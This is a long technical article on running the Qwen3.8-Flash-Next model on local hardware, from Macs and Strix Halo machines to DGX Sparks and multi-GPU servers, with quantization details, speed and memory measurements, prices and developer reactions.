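With this software, the smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, is a strong alternative to Flash-Next on an M3 Ultra. The two performed about equally well in rapid-mlx's short tests with reasoning turned off. On 228 general-knowledge questions, Flash-Next scored 86.8 percent and Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.3 percent. On 100 small programming problems, Flash-Next scored 96 percent and Qwen3.8-27B scored 98 percent. These differences are within the margin of error. Such short tests are weak evidence of performance on long professional tasks, where Flash-Next has a large lead in Qwen's own results.

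rapid-mlx recommends 192 GB of memory and had not tested a 128 GB Mac. During loading, memory use briefly reached 148 GB. nopmobiel's result shows that 128 GB can be enough, at least with different software, but warns that LM Studio may refuse to load the model unless the user turns off its memory check.

### Fitting the model on a 128 GB Strix Halo machine

Sleeping Robots first tried Unsloth's 111 GB UD-Q4_K_XL file. At 8,000 tokens of context, only 1 to 2 GB of memory remained free, and at 32,000 tokens the program crashed. AtomicChat's 92.9 GB file ran on the same machine with a 131,072-token context and left an estimated 17 to 22 GB free.

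Outside the table, Unsloth's file needs about 79 GB and AtomicChat's about 55 GB. Nearly all of the difference comes from the experts, which, judging by the sizes, average about 4.9 bits per weight in Unsloth's file and 3.4 in AtomicChat's. Sleeping Robots attributes the difference to Unsloth storing the vocabulary tables at eight bits, but these contain only 1.3 billion parameters, so storing them at four bits would save 0.6 GB.

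The crash is harder to explain. The weights take 79 GB, the table about 32 GB and the system 10 GB, which adds up to about 121 GB of the 125 GB available and roughly matches the small amount left free. But with mmap on, Linux can drop pages of the table whenever a program needs the space, and going from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens adds well under 1 GB of cache. Sleeping Robots may have run the first test with mmap off, as is usual on these machines. For anyone who wants the higher fidelity of UD-Q4_K_XL, it is worth trying with mmap on before ruling it out.

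The larger file would not be much slower. Raising the experts from 3.4 to 4.9 bits means reading less than 0.5 GB more per token, which adds about 2 milliseconds. On this hardware, memory and fidelity matter more than speed when choosing a file.

AtomicChat's version also leaves less room than you would expect from the free memory, because the machine had moved 5.4 GB to swap, the disk space Linux uses when memory runs short. Sleeping Robots thinks the full 262,144-token context would probably fit, but did not test it. It mentions another 4-bit version, by the developer kingjones777, that reportedly fits at that length and writes 22.9 tokens per second at 8,000 tokens. That version needs its own modified llama.cpp.

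Reading prompts is slow on Strix Halo. In the second round of tests, Sleeping Robots measured 432 tokens per second with a 3,400-token prompt and 292 with a 26,000-token prompt, so the longer one took about a minute and a half. Reading speed depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth, because the program processes many tokens together and can use each weight it reads several times. EngramHalo.cpp, the modified program from the previous section, raised the speed at 26,000 tokens to 395 tokens per second without drafting. This is a larger gain than it brought for writing, which makes it a good choice for long documents.

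### halogen's 4-bit format

Peonist, which makes the closed-source program halogen, made its own version of the weights for Strix Halo. It stores nearly everything at about four bits, with six bits for the layers that connect the streams, whereas AtomicChat's version mainly shrinks the experts. The main file is 62.1 GiB (66.7 GB) and stays in memory, while the table stays on the SSD in a separate 8-bit file of 47.7 GiB.

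Spreading bits evenly across the weights takes more memory but means less data is read per token. At halogen's average of 4.16 bits per weight, the 6.5 billion active parameters come to about 3.4 GB per token, which would raise the ceiling from 41 to 64 tokens per second. halogen's model card gives no absolute speeds, so how much of this gain the program achieves is unclear.

The main risk of this approach is damage to the layers that every token uses. When Peonist tested an earlier version, nearly all of the loss outside the experts came from 12 matrices that produce the attention layers' output. Storing those matrices at eight bits made them statistically indistinguishable from BF16 and added about 0.1 GB. If that result holds, AtomicChat could probably lower the precision of many other layers and make its file faster.

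halogen can also raise QSA's limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. In Peonist's retrieval test at 16,000 tokens, the higher limit recovered two facts that the default had missed, at a cost of about 7 percent of reading speed at 32,000 tokens. Two facts are very little evidence, but they lend some support to the user on Qwen's page who suspected that the limit hurts long tasks.

Peonist advises running halogen on a machine of its own. With the default settings, halogen takes up most of the 128 GB of memory, and if other programs use up the rest, the whole machine may stall for minutes. A smaller version of the main file uses about 8 GiB less but processes prompts somewhat more slowly.

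### One DGX Spark

On release day, Willison used Unsloth's 72.5 and 78.9 GB files on one DGX Spark to generate drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle. His favourite came from the larger file at the highest reasoning effort. Both files fit easily in the machine's 128 GB of memory. Willison gives no speeds, and a few drawings aren't enough to judge how much the compression reduced quality.

*I compared Qwen3 8B and GLM Z1 9B Flash across 4 configurations*, by Morishige, is the most detailed test of a single machine. The article is machine-translated, and its title gives the wrong model names. Morishige used RadixArk's 122 GiB 4-bit version, which he had first expected not to fit. About a week after the release, volunteers published a patch that lets vLLM leave the table on the SSD. The model then took up 79.4 GiB of memory, leaving room to cache about 646,000 tokens, or two and a half conversations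 of the maximum length.

Without drafting, the DGX Spark generated 17.5 tokens per second, slightly fewer than Strix Halo, probably because of the file it ran. RadixArk compresses only the experts and leaves most other parts in BF16, so the program reads a little over 9 GB per token, compared with 5.35 GB for AtomicChat's version. The DGX Spark read about 165 GB of weights per second and Strix Halo about 110 GB, so the DGX Spark might be faster if both ran the same GGUF file with 8-bit attention layers.

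The DGX Spark's main advantage is how quickly it processes prompts. Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it processed a 32,768-token prompt in 21 seconds and a 200,000-token prompt in 101 seconds, or 1,982 tokens per second. Qwen3.8-27B was faster on the shorter prompt, at 16 seconds, but took 186 seconds on the longer one. Morishige attributes Flash-Next's advantage on the longer prompt to sparse attention. Gated DeltaNet probably helps too, but Qwen3.8-27B may also use it.

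For one user, Flash-Next also generates text faster than Qwen3.8-27B, which managed 12.4 tokens per second without drafting. The smaller model is faster for several users at once. With eight simultaneous requests, it generated 136 tokens per second in total with drafting, compared with 103 for Flash-Next.

The setup is fragile. It depends on nine community patches, takes 14 minutes to start and leaves about 10 GiB free. Many agent programs use a setting that requires the model to call a tool, and that setting didn't work with Flash-Next. *Qwen3.8-Flash-FP8 dual sparks*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, reports the same problem with the official 8-bit version, so 4-bit compression probably isn't the cause.

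### Two DGX Sparks

A recipe by pocharlies, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 on 2× NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) with SGLang* (2026), splits RadixArk's version across two machines joined by a fast network cable. Each machine holds about 74 GiB of weights and does part of the work in every layer, so the table doesn't have to stay on disk.

In a 30-minute test with drafting on, the pair wrote 41 to 42 tokens per second for one user. With eight simultaneous requests, it averaged 153 tokens per second in total. Morishige's single machine, also with drafting, reached 28.0 for one user and 92 for eight. The pair was therefore about half again as fast for one user and two thirds faster for eight, though different software may account for part of the gain. Processing a new 72,000-token prompt took 29 seconds, or about 2,500 tokens per second.

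Memory use depends more on the number of conversations than on their length. The Gated DeltaNet layers need about 0.1 GB to summarise a text, and drafting requires several copies of that summary, so each conversation takes up about 0.5 GB. That is enough to hold the KV cache for more than 40,000 tokens on each machine. Serving 16 conversations at once raised the total speed only from 153 to 160 tokens per second, so each user got about half the speed.

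With unified memory, SGLang can crash the whole machine the first time it starts. It compiles code for the graphics chip, by default with one process per processor core, and each process can take up to 7.7 GB from the same pool that holds the model. pocharlies avoids this by limiting the compiler to one process.

Two machines can also run Qwen's official 8-bit version. The forum poster reported 35.5 tokens per second using vLLM, with 116 GB in use on one machine and 121 GB on the other, but didn't say whether drafting was on. This leaves little free memory, and four-bit versions closely match the 8-bit one in NVIDIA's benchmarks, so the 8-bit version is a poor choice for most people.

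### Prices and speeds

Memory shortages made these machines more expensive during 2026. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 for that reason. By November 28, Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) listed a 128 GB machine with the same GB10 chip at $7,901, while a $5,999 model from ASUS had sold out. Comparing brands can save buyers money, since Dell's version cost $1,000 less than NVIDIA's in October, according to Clark's *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup* (2026).

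Strix Halo machines with 128 GB started at $3,499.99 in November, less than the $3,999 AMD asked for its own model in June (Khullar, 2026, *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo*).

NVIDIA now also sells a 64 GB DGX Spark from $4,999, according to Kampman's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (2026). The smaller files should fit in its memory if the table is kept on the SSD, but a Strix Halo machine with twice the memory costs less.

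Whether the DGX Spark is worth more than twice the price depends on prompt length. At the measured speeds, processing a new prompt of 32,768 tokens and generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 80 seconds on a DGX Spark, three minutes on Strix Halo and four on the M3 Ultra. For short questions, Strix Halo is at least as fast as the DGX Spark. Agents usually add to an existing conversation, so the software can reuse its earlier work and process only the new text.

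The table gives speeds in tokens per second, with the prompt length in brackets for reading speeds. The speeds aren't strictly comparable because the testers used different files, programs and prompts. Prices are from November 28, and the Mac testers didn't give prices for their machines.

| Machine | Price | Version | Memory used | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook, M5 Max, 64 GB | – | AtomicChat, 84.9 GB | 46 GB | 518 (512) | 36.0 |
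| Mac, M5 Max, 128 GB | – | nopmobiel, 4-bit MLX | 104 GB | – | 61.0 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 256 GB | – | rapid-mlx, 4-bit MLX | 103–105 GB | 615 (2,012) to 176 (32,732) | 25.7 to 19.7 |
| Strix Halo, 128 GB | from $3,500 | AtomicChat, 92.9 GB, tested by Sleeping Robots | 55–60 GB, plus up to 38 GB of table | 432 (3,400) to 292 (26,000) | 21.9 to 15.5 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $7,901 | RadixArk, 4-bit, tested by Morishige | 85 GB, plus cache | 1,560 (32,768) to 1,982 (200,000) | 17.5 |
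| Two DGX Sparks | $15,802 | RadixArk, 4-bit, tested by pocharlies | 79 GB each, plus cache | 2,500 (72,000) | 41–42 with drafting |
| Two DGX Sparks | $15,802 | Qwen, 8-bit, from *Qwen3.8-Flash-FP8 dual sparks* | 116 and 121 GB | 1,803 (2,048) | 35.5, drafting not stated |

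## Running it on graphics cards and servers

A graphics card reads its own memory many times faster than a desktop processor reads main memory, but most cards have too little memory for even the most compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Their owners have to split the model between the card's memory and main memory. This model splits well because they can put the n-gram table in main memory with almost no loss of speed, then move the experts there one layer at a time if the card runs out of space.

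### How llama.cpp splits the model

llama.cpp can put each tensor in either memory. If a layer's experts are in main memory, the card sends the CPU a list of 2,560 numbers, the CPU does the multiplication and sends 2,560 numbers back. The weights stay where they are. The cost of keeping a part in main memory therefore depends on how much of it the program reads for each token. For Unsloth's 72.5 GB file, the sizes worked out in earlier sections give:

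| Part | Size | Read per token |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that every token uses | 3.9 GB | about 3.2 GB |
| Experts | 39.8 GB | about 0.8 GB |
| N-gram table | 28.8 GB | a few kilobytes |

The parts that every token uses should go on the card first, then as many experts as fit. `-ot per_layer_token_embd=CPU` keeps the table in main memory, and `-ncmoe N` does the same for the experts of N layers.

### A desktop with one RTX 5090

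The user on Qwen's Hugging Face page who examined this file first ran it on a desktop CPU alone, which generated about 11 tokens per second. Using more than eight threads barely increased that speed, but prompt processing kept getting faster up to 24 threads, which suggests that memory bandwidth limited generation. Adding an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB of memory, and tuning both options raised the generation speed to 52.0 tokens per second.

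Given the sizes above, the card has room for the shared parts and roughly two thirds of the experts. Each layer's experts take up 0.83 GB. When the user set `-ncmoe` one step too low, the speed fell to 3.7 tokens per second, a third of the CPU-only speed, with no error message. The graphics driver probably moved the excess to main memory, so the card had to fetch it over a slow link for every token. It is safest to start with a high `-ncmoe` value, lower it while watching the speed, and leave a layer or two of margin for other programs that use the card.

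With the RTX 5090, the user's 96 GB desktop has 128 GB of memory in total, enough for Unsloth's smallest four-bit file, which is 93.7 GB. The user had concluded from that file size that a 96 GB desktop has to run a 1-bit or 2-bit version. The four-bit file has 90 percent top-1 agreement with the original model, compared with 77 percent for the 1-bit file. It would require keeping more of the experts in main memory, which would lower the speed to roughly 35 tokens per second at the rate implied by the CPU test, about 44 GB per second. The higher agreement seems well worth the loss of speed.

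In another discussion on Qwen's page, a commenter recommends the same file for an RTX 5090 with 60 GB of main memory, but gives no speed. This should work if the table stays on the SSD, since the rest needs at most 65 GB. Another commenter has a laptop with a 24 GB card and 64 GB of main memory, and an application reported that even the smallest version was too big for it. That version should fit, with or without the table in memory. The application may have compared the file with main memory alone. A third person asked about a 16 GB card with 32 GB of main memory. That is too small, because the 1-bit file needs 44 GB outside the table, which leaves 4 GB of the combined 48 GB for everything else.

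An RTX 5090 can also hold a four-bit Qwen3.8-27B entirely in its own memory. The user reports a perplexity of 5.68 for that model and 4.01 for the 1-bit Flash-Next, but the lower score is weak evidence that Flash-Next gives better answers. Flash-Next may have memorised more of the test text, as it seems to have done in qtum's test.

### A 111 GB file on a 96 GB card

NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, can hold all of the four-bit model except the table. Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_XL is 111.3 GB, of which about 32 GB is the table. The other 79 GB fit on the card, along with the 6.6 GB that the attention layers need for a full 262,144-token context. The computer needs another 32 GB of main memory or a fast SSD for the table.

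Unsloth reports a baseline of 100 tokens per second on this card without drafting, but doesn't name the file it used. HelixML's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Eight GPUs* (2026) puts the combined memory bandwidth of eight such cards at 12.8 TB per second, or 1.6 TB per second each. If Unsloth used UD-Q4_K_XL, reading the active weights would take under 4 of the 10 milliseconds needed for each token. The rest would be fixed overhead, as on the slower machines in the previous section, so a card with faster memory would increase generation speed by less than the increase in bandwidth.

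Primitive ran its own four-bit version with vLLM on one RTX PRO 6000, keeping the table in main memory, and generated 74.4 tokens per second. This version leaves everything except the experts at 16 bits, so the card reads about 9.6 GB per token, compared with an estimated 5.8 GB for UD-Q4_K_XL. That would explain nearly all of the difference from Unsloth's result.

Primitive's setup needs about 100 GB of free main memory, because its table is also at 16 bits. For people with less, Primitive published a modification that reads the table from an SSD, and tested it on a closely related version of the model:

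| Table location | One request | 32 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 84.5 | 517–524 |
| SSD, with server memory capped at 48 GB | 77–79 | 427–436 |
| SSD, without a cap | 50–62 | 197–397 |

(Speeds are in tokens per second.)

With the cap, keeping the table on the SSD reduces speed by 8 percent for one user and 17 percent for 32. These measurements are much better evidence than the two EngramHalo.cpp runs because the weights were the same each time. Surprisingly, the server ran slower when allowed more memory. Loading the model streams 172 GB through the operating system's file cache, which pushes out the pages of the table. The cap limits this because the server's reads can then displace only its own pages. Primitive also made smaller tables of 49 and 32 GB, which come within 5 to 6 percent of the original speed without a cap.

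### Whether RAM or VRAM makes "relatively little difference"

The Strix Halo results in the previous section already cast doubt on Unsloth's statement that the choice between main memory and graphics memory hardly matters. Tests with graphics cards are stronger evidence against it:

| Where the weights are | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| All in main memory | Desktop CPU | about 11 |
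| Table and about a third of the experts in main memory | Same desktop with an RTX 5090 | 52 |
| Only the table in main memory | RTX PRO 6000, Primitive's version | 74 |
| Not stated | RTX PRO 6000, Unsloth's test | 100 |

A 5,000-token answer takes almost eight minutes at 11 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 100. The first two rows give the most reliable comparison because they come from the same file and computer.

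Unsloth then says, more carefully and correctly, that main memory comes closer to a card's speed with this model than with most others. A four-bit Qwen3.8-27B reads 15.6 GB for every token. With that model, the same desktop CPU would generate about 3 tokens per second and an RTX PRO 6000 could in theory reach about 100, a gap of up to 35 times, compared with nine for Flash-Next.

LMSYS found on four H200 cards that the original statement is also true for the n-gram table alone. The freed card memory let that server cache 3.28 million tokens of conversation instead of 1.84 million.

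### Four or eight RTX 3090s

The RTX 3090, a 24 GB consumer card from 2020, is popular with people who build their own multi-card machines. VnimanieAI's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-W4A16* is a four-bit version made for these machines. It puts 66 GB on the cards and the 102 GB table in main memory. Four cards can handle 98,304 tokens of context with drafting turned off, and eight can handle the full 262,144.

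VnimanieAI measured 67 tokens per second on eight cards without drafting. The machine processed a 32,000-token prompt in 11.7 seconds and a 200,000-token prompt in 81 seconds, slightly faster than one DGX Spark.

The available figure for four cards comes second-hand from MindStudio, which makes software for building AI agents. The company describes a machine that generated 55 to 61 tokens per second in vLLM, about twice as fast as llama.cpp on the same cards, but doesn't say whether drafting was on. The ratio is plausible, because llama.cpp gives each card a set of whole layers and the cards take turns, whereas in vLLM all the cards work on each layer together. llama.cpp has a mode similar to vLLM's, but its developers turned it off for this model.

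### FP8, NVFP4 and AWQ

Server programs use different formats from llama.cpp, and each format depends on what the cards can compute.

Qwen's official FP8 version uses scales for blocks 128 weights wide. Even the n-gram table is in FP8, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8*, a 6-bit version made from the official files for two 64 GB cards. At 186 GB, the FP8 version needs a multi-card server or one of the largest data-centre cards. VnimanieAI found that it doesn't run on the RTX 3090, which has no FP8 support.

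NVFP4 represents each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 16 weights. The scale takes eight bits, so NVFP4 uses an average of 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight, the same as llama.cpp's Q4_0, but its blocks are half as long and its values lie closer together near zero. On the eight example weights from the section on compression, the typical error would be about 0.023 instead of 0.026. On the model's real experts, lesj0610 measured an error of 9.4 percent. NVIDIA's Blackwell cards, such as the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000, can compute with these numbers directly.

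AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, is a method for choosing 4-bit integers. Like llama.cpp's importance matrix, it uses sample text to find the weights that multiply large inputs. Before rounding, it multiplies those weights by a factor s and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the result unchanged:

w × x = (s × w) × (x / s)

The rounding error in the scaled weight stays about the same size, but it now multiplies a smaller input, so s = 2 halves its effect. If s is too large, the scaled weight might become the largest in its group and make the rounding coarser for the others.

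AWQ versions usually have "W4A16" in their names, meaning 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The card converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so older cards can run these versions. VnimanieAI's version also uses 4-bit integers, but with plain rounding and no sample text. The company tried AWQ first but couldn't fit the process into 256 GB of main memory.

### The layers that stay uncompressed

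Nearly all of the community's server versions compress the experts and little else:

| Version | Experts | Attention layers | N-gram table | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lesj0610 | NVFP4 | 16-bit | 16-bit | not tested |
| Primitive | NVFP4 | 16-bit | 16-bit | vLLM |
| MagneticLab | NVFP4 | not stated | 4-bit, 28.8 GB | vLLM with modified files |
| yobo2u, in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ* | AWQ | 16-bit | 16-bit | SGLang with a patch |
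| *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ-W4A16* | AWQ | 16-bit | 16-bit | modified vLLM recommended for older cards |
| VnimanieAI | 4-bit integers | 4-bit integers | 16-bit | vLLM |

The experts make up so much of the main model that compressing the rest saves little space. Publishers also expect compression to damage some small parts easily. An error in a router can send a token to the wrong expert, and an error in QSA's indexer can make the layer read the wrong part of the text. In Gated DeltaNet, errors can build up in the state that the layer carries forward. Keeping these parts at higher precision is sensible, but it limits the speed for a single user. In Primitive's version, the 16-bit layers account for about 85 percent of the data read per token.

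VnimanieAI's tests suggest that compressing the attention layers can make the model perform worse. The company compared its version with an AWQ version by the developer cyankiwi, which keeps attention at 16 bits and uses one scale for every 32 weights instead of every 128. On 40 graduate-level science questions with a limit of 32,768 tokens, cyankiwi's version got 26 right and VnimanieAI's got 19. VnimanieAI had chosen half of the questions because its version had previously run out of tokens on them, so the score is biased against it. But even on the other half, its version wrote a median of 9,812 tokens per answer, almost three times as many as cyankiwi's 3,391. An earlier test with 50 simple tasks had shown no problem.

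The two versions differ in several ways, so the attention layers may not be the main cause. Either way, a compressed model can stay accurate and still become much slower to use. VnimanieAI's version scored 87 percent on the full set of 198 questions, up from 60 percent, with a limit of 131,072 tokens for the questions it hadn't finished. VnimanieAI itself recommends cyankiwi's version to anyone with more than four 24 GB cards.

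The experts' unusual dimensions, which cause trouble for GGUF files, also affect how servers divide the work. Each expert's down matrix has rows of 640 weights, or five groups of 128. Splitting every row across eight cards would give each card 80 weights, less than one group. Servers therefore give each card 64 complete experts per layer, an arrangement called expert parallelism. VnimanieAI requires it for its version, and vLLM's recipe requires it for the official FP8 version on eight cards.

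### Several users at once

vLLM and SGLang are built to answer many requests at the same time. They compute the next token for all users in one pass, so the card reads the shared layers once for everyone. The experts benefit less, because users need different ones. If 32 users each need 10 of the 512 experts in a layer, chosen independently, the card has to read about 240. For Primitive's version, that comes to about 41 GB per pass instead of 9.6 GB, but the pass produces 32 tokens. Total speed could therefore rise up to 7.5-fold. Primitive measured 483.8 tokens per second with 32 requests, 6.5 times the speed with one.

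The table gives total tokens per second for different numbers of simultaneous requests. The A800 and MI355X are data-centre cards from NVIDIA and AMD.

| Cards | Version | Drafting | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | Primitive, vLLM | off | 74 | – | – | 484 |
| Eight RTX 3090, 24 GB each | VnimanieAI, vLLM | on | 100–107 | 395 | 526 | – |
| Four A800, 80 GB each | yobo2u, SGLang | probably on | 154 | 804 | 1,371 | 1,829 |
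| One MI355X, 288 GB | AMD's 4-bit version, vLLM | probably off | – | 751 | – | 1,282 |

With 32 requests, each user gets about 15 tokens per second from the RTX PRO 6000, 57 from the four A800s and 40 from the MI355X. The testers used different prompts and cards, so the table doesn't show whether vLLM or SGLang is faster.

Splitting one copy of the model across more cards adds little speed. In vLLM's tests, eight MI355X cards generated 1,831 tokens per second for 32 users, only 43 percent more than one card. Running separate copies is more efficient if each fits in memory. HelixML ran two copies of the official FP8 version on eight RTX PRO 6000s, four cards per copy, and reached 3,341 tokens per second with 64 requests. Drafting made HelixML's server 72 percent faster for a single request but 5 percent slower with 32 requests, so it is better turned off on a busy server.

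HelixML's most useful change was to how it distributed requests between the two copies of the model. Follow-up requests start much faster on the copy that has already processed the conversation, but the software had been sending some of them to the other copy. Fixing this cut the wait for the first token from 2.5 to 0.29 seconds. An organisation whose staff mostly use coding agents would probably notice the shorter wait more than a higher total speed.

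Figures for the newest data-centre cards are far higher, but they may count more than the tokens the model writes. SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on B300* lists 72,091 tokens per second per card on a coding-agent workload, at 100 tokens per second per user. If the model wrote all of those tokens, one card would be serving about 720 users at once. The figure more likely includes the long prompts that agents send, much of which the server has already cached. NVIDIA reports more than 16,000 tokens per second per card for its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 cards, at over 200 tokens per second per user.

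### When to choose a server program

llama.cpp is the simpler choice for one person, or for a few people who rarely use the model at the same time. It can leave experts in main memory and run files well below four bits. In the vLLM and SGLang setups above, only the table goes to main memory, so the cards must hold at least 66 GB of weights. vLLM or SGLang is worth considering for a small organisation with enough graphics memory once several people or agents regularly work at the same time. None of these testers measured llama.cpp with several users, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

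Server programs also take more work to set up. Primitive's server appears healthy but never responds to requests unless the user changes how vLLM starts its worker processes. On RTX 3090s, vLLM's usual code optimiser hung indefinitely, and with it turned off and no suitable replacement, VnimanieAI got 9 tokens per second instead of 105. HelixML's server set aside 38 GiB for cached text on one start and 4.5 GiB on a nearly identical second start, so HelixML now sets the amount by hand. Some early obstacles are gone, because vLLM 0.30.0 and later can run the model without a special image, and vLLM now moves the official FP8 table to main memory by default on NVIDIA cards.

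Saving money is rarely a good reason to run the model on your own hardware. An RTX PRO 6000 running constantly at 484 tokens per second generates about 1.7 million tokens an hour. Alibaba charges about 5 yuan, less than one US dollar, for that much output from its hosted model, plus the cost of the prompts. An organisation that buys its own cards needs another reason, such as keeping its documents in-house.

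## How developers received the release and its licence

Developers, especially those who already owned a machine with 128 GB of memory, mostly welcomed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They complained about its size, the price of memory, the licence and the long reasoning they had come to expect from Qwen's models. Much of the public discussion took place on Hacker News and Hugging Face in the days around the release. People who post there are a self-selected group with a strong interest in local models, so their comments don't show how widely other developers shared these views.

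### Expectations before the release

The day before the release, garo-pro posted the ModelScope countdown page on Hacker News under the title *Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next releasing tomorrow (125B a6B)*. A commenter, SwellJoe, replied, "Finally, a reason to own a 128GB Strix Halo or GB10 device." (GB10 is the chip in the DGX Spark.) SwellJoe already had a Strix Halo machine but preferred a desktop with two 32 GB graphics cards. SwellJoe considered Qwen's 27B and Google's Gemma 31B the best local models, and both fit comfortably in 64 GB, so the extra memory had brought little benefit.

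SwellJoe guessed that Flash-Next would generate 25 to 30 tokens per second on Strix Halo. This estimate was somewhat too high for ordinary llama.cpp but about right with drafting.

Another commenter in the thread estimated the model's quality with a rule of thumb. It takes the geometric mean of a sparse model's total and active parameters as the size of an equally capable dense model:

√(125 × 6) ≈ 27.4 billion

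By this rule, Flash-Next should match Qwen3.8-27B. The two are less than a point apart on SWE-bench Pro, but Flash-Next leads by 22 points on JobBench and 16.5 on DeepSWE in Qwen's results. The rule doesn't account for the n-gram table or any differences in training, so it is useful only as a first guess.

Several people were disappointed because they had hoped for a 35-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active parameters. One owner of an RTX 5090 and another of a 64 GB Mac assumed that Flash-Next was too large for their machines. But in later tests, a desktop with an RTX 5090 and 96 GB of main memory ran Unsloth's smallest file well, and AtomicChat ran an 85 GB file on a 64 GB MacBook, though that MacBook had a much newer chip than the commenter's Mac.

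### Whether a four-bit version would fit

On release day, the only compressed file many people could find was Unsloth's 72.5 GB "1-bit" version. One Hacker News commenter thought a four-bit version under 100 GB was unlikely and suspected that the model wouldn't run in 128 GB of unified memory. Another wrote that the release would be much less interesting if Strix Halo couldn't run it at four bits.

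The first commenter was too pessimistic. Unsloth's guide now lists four-bit files of 93.7 and 111.3 GB, and AtomicChat's 92.9 GB file ran on a 128 GB Strix Halo machine with a context of 131,072 tokens. However, the larger Unsloth file crashed on the same machine at 32,000 tokens, so the commenter's doubt was reasonable for that file.

Other commenters guessed correctly that the n-gram table could stay on an SSD. One expected this to need changes to llama.cpp or vLLM. llama.cpp's existing mmap feature turned out to be enough, although special code can fetch the table's rows faster.

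The complaint about the smallest file has proved more accurate, since even the most compressed versions are still over 70 GB. Leaving the table on disk greatly reduces the memory they need, but few people could have known that on the first day.

### The price of memory

Commenters who had bought Strix Halo machines early remembered paying $1,400 to $1,600. By August the price was $3,500 to $4,000. In garo-pro's thread, SwellJoe had just called the model a reason to own such a machine, but said ordinary server work didn't justify the new price. SwellJoe hoped it would fall below $2,000, but in late November the cheapest 128 GB machines still cost about $3,500.

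The hosted version makes that price hard to justify on cost alone. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* gives Alibaba's price as $0.47 per million output tokens. At that rate, $3,500 buys about 7.4 billion tokens, which would take a machine generating 20 tokens per second almost 12 years to produce. This comparison leaves out the hosted version's charge for prompts, which can be considerable for coding agents, and the cost of electricity for the local machine.

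### Praise for the design

Many of the favourable comments concerned the architecture. Hacker News users liked that only 6 billion of the model's 125 billion parameters are active, because this suits Macs, DGX Sparks and other machines with plenty of fairly slow memory. One user described the release as "Opus 4.6 Max" running at 30 tokens per second on a $5,000 MacBook. The speed was realistic, but the comparison with Claude relied on scores for the uncompressed model, which no MacBook can hold in memory.

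The n-gram table attracted the most curiosity. One commenter thought this was the first public release with such a table, while others said the idea had already appeared in Meituan's LongCat, Google's Gemma or a DeepSeek paper. Another commenter wished for models with interchangeable knowledge stores, so that a user could load one on gardening and later swap it for one on car repair. Flash-Next doesn't offer this because Qwen trained the table together with the rest of the model, and its rows are lists of numbers that work only with this model's other weights.

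Willison, whose blog many developers follow, called the model "pretty big" and wrote that having only 6 billion active parameters made it significantly faster. Willison was still exploring the model and did not judge its quality beyond choosing a favourite among the pelican drawings.

The AI newsletter Interconnects treated the release mainly as a preview. It expected similar architectures to become more popular and developers to fix their software before Qwen4 arrived. Some Hacker News users had said much the same, and one warned that Qwen's "Next" models were usually "undercooked". Interconnects was right about the software. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), llama.cpp, Ollama, MLX, vLLM and SGLang could all run the first open Qwen4 model when it came out in December.

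Qwen says the table is easy to move off accelerators that are short of memory. Constantin sees US export controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, as a reason for this design. That is plausible, but the design also lowers costs for companies with good chips, and Qwen emphasises cost.

The moderators of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, gathered the discussion into a single "megathread". One of them, smcleod, announced it on Qwen's Hugging Face page and thanked the Qwen team. Daily News' *Reddit Community Prepares for the Release of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* lists topics including compression formats, chat templates, server settings and "abliteration", which alters a model so that it no longer refuses requests. The summary describes the release as still to come, so these are probably topics people planned to discuss rather than reactions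 to the model.

### Long reasoning

The most common complaint about the model's behaviour was that it would "overthink", repeatedly questioning its own conclusions before answering. One Hacker News user parodied this habit with a string of "wait" and "actually" while hoping that the new model would reason more directly.

Most of these complaints were about Qwen3.8-27B, since few people had run Flash-Next yet. One user reported that the 27B model often spent 5 to 10 minutes on prompts that a Gemma 4 model answered in under 20 seconds, and that Qwen's answers were often wrong. In the earlier thread, SwellJoe considered the 27B model capable enough for real work but too slow for interactive use because it reasoned so much.

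Others replied that the amount of reasoning depends on the task and the settings. One user found that Qwen3.8 second-guessed itself most on open-ended single prompts, which people tend to try first with a new model, but could be quite concise when given clear requirements or an obvious next step. Another had seen it get stuck in a loop and recommended medium effort instead of the default, "xhigh". A third capped the reasoning in llama.cpp. But one user described the same problem in practical work, with the model loading a file, analysing it and then second-guessing itself over and over.

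BatiAI's requests for answers of a set length failed, which suggests that Flash-Next has the same weakness in at least some cases. These failures support the advice to choose instructions carefully, although a length limit is a clear requirement. Lower effort is worth trying first for everyday questions, but Qwen warns that it can backfire on long tasks.

Reasoning length also affects price comparisons, because a model with cheap tokens can still cost more per task if it uses several times as many. One commenter cited figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis showing an average cost per task of $0.25 for Qwen3.8-27B and $0.05 for OpenAI's Luna. For people running a model locally, longer reasoning mainly means a longer wait.

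### "A 4B dummy in a 512-expert costume"

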